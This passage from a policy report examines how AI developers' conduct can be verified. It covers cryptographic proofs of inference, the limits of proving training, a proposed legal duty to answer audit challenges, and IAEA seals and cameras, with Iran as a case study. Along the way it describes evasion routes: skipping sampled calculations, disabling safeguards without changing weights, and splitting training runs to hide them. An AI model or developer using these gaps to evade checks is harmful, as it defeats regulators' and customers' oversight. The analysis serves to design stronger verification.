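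FlashProve-Next does not change the developer's normal software. It records intermediate results as the model runs, then proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within normal rounding. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of the main calculations. But with the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the calculations in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale changes, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. Lowering the share that a developer could skip from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples per response from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

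### Why training is harder to prove

A proof of inference starts from finished weights, but a proof of training has to show that each update to the weights followed from the previous weights, the training data and the agreed method.

The first problem is scale. In an earlier example, 100,000 H100s took about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If proving the training took 70 times as much computation as the training itself, which is probably optimistic, the same chips would need more than five and a half years to prove the whole run. The developer would also need the weights from each step it might have to prove. One copy of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a long run has many thousands of steps.

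Random checks help less with training than with inference, because a short stretch of forbidden training can change everything the model does afterwards, while a swapped answer affects only one customer. If a developer used banned data in 0.01% of its training steps, 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding one of those steps. Even proving every step would not show whether the data contained dangerous material under an innocent label.

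Researchers are still working on proving the training of large language models. Ansari's April survey rated this task as still needing research, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites zkLLMPoT, an October 2026 system for doing it.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof of inference shows only which weights produced an answer, not whether they are safe. If the auditor missed a model's ability to help design a weapon, FlashProve would still confirm that customers were getting that model. The proof also does not cover the classifiers around a model, so a developer could switch off a safeguard without changing the weights. In Sable, the customer has to see the full text given to the model, including anything the developer added, because with a hidden instruction the proof would be for a different request from the one the customer sent.

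Proofs also cannot reveal undeclared use. According to Razzaq, Anthropic hopes that regulators could use them to confirm that chips are serving customers, which would support limits on training. As with attestation, this works only if the regulator knows about all the developer's chips. The regulator would also need a good estimate of how much work the chips can do. Song notes that a proof shows that the developer has a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU performed it. Otherwise, a developer could claim that serving customers kept all its chips busy while it trained a new model on half of them.

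Developers might adopt proofs of inference for their own reasons, such as detecting an intruder who has tampered with a server. *AViD Workshop 2026* records Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype, which Anthropic later kept by releasing FlashProve. But the commitment does not oblige anyone to use the prototype, which was tested on a Meta model rather than on Claude.

### A duty to answer challenges

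None of the laws described earlier requires a developer to publish a commitment to its weights. A developer could promise this in its published safety framework, and California's SB 53 would then make it keep the promise until it revised the framework. The European Commission can demand information and access from providers of the most capable models, and might be able to request proofs that way. An explicit duty in a statute would be more reliable. It would need at least four parts:

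1. Before offering a model, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights and proves that the auditor tested the same weights.
2. The developer publishes a hash of its responses at fixed intervals and keeps the records behind it.
3. An auditor draws responses at random, and the developer supplies proofs within a deadline, such as 24 hours.
4. A failed or missing proof counts as a breach unless the developer can show an innocent cause.

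The last part would put the burden of explanation on the developer, which has the weights, the logs and the engineers. The law would also need to allow for honest failures. Sable, for example, can't produce a proof if a number in the calculation goes outside its permitted range. Song aims for honest services to fail at most about once in a million responses. At that rate, a developer with three unexplained failures in 300 would have little excuse.

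A contract could contain the same four duties, and a government buying AI services would be better placed to demand and enforce them than an unpaid evaluator.

The penalty must still exceed what the developer gains. If swapping models saves $100 million and the auditor has a 95% chance of noticing, the penalty must be at least $105 million under the deterrence model from the first section. A European fine of 3% of turnover could reach that for a company with $3.5 billion in revenue. California's penalty could reach it only if the legislature raised the maximum or treated each swapped response as a separate violation.

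## Nuclear safeguards: a treaty with seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors have combined a legal duty to provide evidence with devices that collect it for more than fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear programmes into weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

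### What a state agrees to

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, keeps accounts of it, and lets inspectors take their own measurements. The agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the treaty, and any amendment needs the consent of both parties, so the state cannot rewrite its duties alone the way Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. A state can still leave the treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

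The state can object to particular inspectors, much as OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, but repeated refusals go to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The agency must protect commercial secrets, and it reports its findings mainly to the Board.

The agreement aims for "timely detection" of diversion and for deterrence through the risk of early detection, but it does not promise to prevent diversion. The IAEA uses two figures from its safeguards glossary to decide how much material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice a loss. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal weapon parts.

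| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

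Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, at least 20% of highly enriched uranium, and around 90% of weapons-grade uranium. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary equipment, and they exclude the time needed to assemble the bomb.

### One container, from declaration to the Board

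Suppose a state stores 50 kg of uranium, enriched to 60%, in a steel container. That is 30 kg of uranium-235 (50 × 0.6), more than a significant quantity.

1. The state declares the contents and location. An inspector measures the uranium and compares the result with the operator's records.
2. The inspector threads a wire through the closure and fastens the ends inside a small numbered metal seal. Technicians have already scratched a unique pattern inside the seal and photographed it.
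3. Between visits, a camera may watch the storeroom. The IAEA's newest cameras have tamper-indicating housings, long-lasting batteries and three layers of cryptographic protection for their data.
4. At the next visit, the inspector examines the container and wire, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one to Vienna. Technicians there compare the scratches with the photographs. The IAEA has also introduced a seal that inspectors can check on the spot.

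Accounting for nuclear material is the main safeguard, and the seals and cameras support it. If a seal is intact, the inspector doesn't have to measure the same uranium again.

If the inspector finds the wire cut, that counts as an anomaly under the IAEA's glossary, not as proof that anyone took uranium. A forklift may have caught the wire, or workers may have opened the container in an emergency, in which case someone should have notified the agency by the fastest means available. The inspector questions the operator, reviews the camera recordings and measures the uranium again. If all 50 kg is there, the inspector attaches a new seal and the matter is probably over.

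If uranium is missing, or the state refuses to allow the measurement, the agency's director general can report this to the Board. The Board can call on the state to act without delay, even if the state disputes the matter. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no uranium has been diverted, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Board does not have to prove that the state built a weapon or even moved the uranium. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

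The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. By the agency's estimates, a state that took the container's uranium the day after a check could have the metal parts ready before the next check. Electronic seals and cameras that send data to Vienna can alert the agency sooner, but only where the state permits them.

### Why anyone can cut the seal

The metal seal is a button three-quarters of an inch wide, and its wire is easy to cut. In *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, an ethnographic study of the agency, Weichselbraun reports that a seal costs up to $40, of which only $3 pays for materials and the rest for handling, including registration and checking. New inspectors learn to tie a particular knot because technicians in Vienna also examine the knot.

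A stronger lock would add little, because the state owns the building and has the time and tools to eventually break any lock the agency fitted. A lock might also keep workers from reaching the material in a fire, and few governments would let an international body shut them out of their own plants. A tamper-evident seal only has to make it very hard to open the container and close it again without leaving a trace.

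It is hard to establish whether the metal seal does this job. Technicians told Weichselbraun that nobody had defeated it in more than forty years, but a specialist she cites points out that a defeated seal is, by definition, one that nobody detects. Someone could also leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container, so inspectors have to examine the container too. Where measuring the material again would be difficult, the agency normally uses two independent methods, such as a seal and a camera. If each had a 10% chance of missing an intrusion, and the failures were independent, both would miss only 1% of intrusions. But neither is much use if the state bars the inspectors and withholds the recordings.

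### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors use the phrase "continuity of knowledge" for the unbroken record that connects an old measurement to the present. If they measured the container in March, and the seal and camera show that nobody has opened or moved it since, they still know in June what is inside.

Inspectors can often repair a gap in the record of an object by finding the object and measuring it again. A gap in the record of a process is harder to repair. If nobody monitors a workshop for a year while it makes centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, inspectors can't tell how many have left by counting the ones still there.

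### Iran since 2021

Iran had used seals as a political signal long before 2021. In August 2005, after Iran notified the agency, workers at a plant in Isfahan cut seals that inspectors had fitted during talks with Britain, France and Germany. The Board held an emergency meeting within days and found Iran in non-compliance the next month. Iran removed more seals in January 2006, and in February the Board referred the case to the Security Council. Weichselbraun notes that Iran had removed other seals in July 2004 without a comparable outcry, so the political meaning of a broken seal depends on the circumstances.

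In 2015 Iran accepted much closer monitoring as part of a deal that lifted sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra access in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors could no longer enter the workshops that made centrifuges, or visit undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that Iran had been applying provisionally. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, though the agency considers it still legally obliged to do so.

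Many of the cameras stayed in place at first, but Iran kept the recordings. In September 2021, according to Crisis Group, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran's failure to give access to the monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" continuity of knowledge. In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 deal. Grossi warned that unless Iran restored them within three or four weeks, the agency could not piece together what had happened in the meantime.

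Iran hid its centrifuge production by removing the cameras, but the removal itself was certain to be detected, as was Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment. In both cases, any deterrent effect therefore depended entirely on the penalty.

The cameras required by the safeguards agreement itself stayed in place, and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants. So the agency could still estimate in June 2025 that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. If all of the 440.9 kg was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

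On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States followed on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that nothing allowed Iran to suspend the safeguards agreement. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended that arrangement in November.

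By June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form, or where. Satellite images from February had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Further American and Israeli attacks from 28 February stopped all inspections until June. The agency could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about the material at several Iranian facilities, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

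The situation had barely improved by November 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency was inspecting only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%. Inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks on the highly enriched uranium and did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the first attacks began.

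Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening more attacks. It also worried about leaks, because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. The four countries cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented the inspectors from returning.

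The seals and cameras stopped producing evidence because Iran removed some of them and kept inspectors away from others, and because of the war. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but it also interrupted the checks that might have shown where the uranium went. Nothing in the agency's account suggests that anyone secretly defeated a seal or camera, and none of this shows that Iran has built a bomb.

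### The comparison with AI

Ansari sees parallels between nuclear material and advanced AI chips. Both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, come from a concentrated supply chain and can be counted. A register of chips would correspond to nuclear accounting, and measuring a site's power use would correspond to environmental sampling, in which inspectors take swabs to look for traces of nuclear work. Ansari quotes Mauricio Baker, who concluded in a 2023 study that, with some preparation, verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than the verification problems already handled in nuclear arms control.

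Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium. Uranium often moves through a plant as a gas, liquid or powder, and some of it sticks to the pipes, so the agency has to report how much is unaccounted for with a margin of error. Chips are separate objects, so an honest count should be exact. But finding a chip where it should be does not show what it computed last month. Regulators would also have to keep lowering a cap on computing power, whereas 25 kg of uranium-235 will be just as dangerous in ten years.

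Ansari models the case for tamper-evident AI hardware on the agency's approach. If a hostile state altered some of its chips, inspectors might detect this by cutting open a sample or finding gaps in the register. Sabotage during design or manufacture is more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

Critics of the comparison object that software is easy to copy. If someone steals a container of uranium, the container is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The thief may also have the model running within hours, while the agency's schedule is based on the weeks or months it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. Ansari cites research suggesting that copying the largest models is somewhat easier to notice because they can reach terabytes in size. This reply is weak because large data centres routinely move that much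 data.

A better reply is that inspectors can watch the chips, which nobody can copy, and that large training runs take time. In the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s took about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 took about 290. Monthly inspections would give inspectors roughly one chance to catch the first run and nine or ten to catch the second, provided they knew where the chips were. Inspections would help against forbidden training but not the theft of a finished model.

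Training also leaves weaker traces than fissile material, which is radioactive and can set off detectors at a border. Large training runs consume a lot of electricity and give off heat, but so do climate simulations, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would fail to distinguish the two. Software that also monitors network and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work.

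A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it up. One analysis that Ansari cites shows how a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could pass as 58 separate runs of 10²². Nuclear inspectors use the term protracted diversion for the same trick, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material that eventually add up to a significant quantity. They look for it by balancing the accounts over a long period. AI inspectors could do something similar if cloud companies pooled their records, since no single company would see all 58 runs.

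Finally, no international inspectorate for AI exists. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with developers, and neither has a legal right to enter data centres around the world. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained much of its power to look for undeclared activities only in the 1990s, after some states turned out to have hidden material and sites from it. Haydn Belfield, who has proposed a similar agency for AI, accepts that building one could take years or decades.

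Ansari proposes starting with domestic rules, then adding agreements between pairs of countries, and building a multilateral system last. Ansari says nuclear governance developed this way, from American–Soviet agreements to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the first American–Soviet limits on nuclear arsenals came in 1972, after the treaty was in force. The plan does not depend on this precedent, though, and domestic rules would be useful even if no treaty followed.

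Domestic rules also avoid much of the difficulty the agency has had with Iran. If a company expelled inspectors from its data centre, it could face a court order, which the police could enforce. But a government that wanted to shield its developers from foreign inspectors could still do what Iran did.
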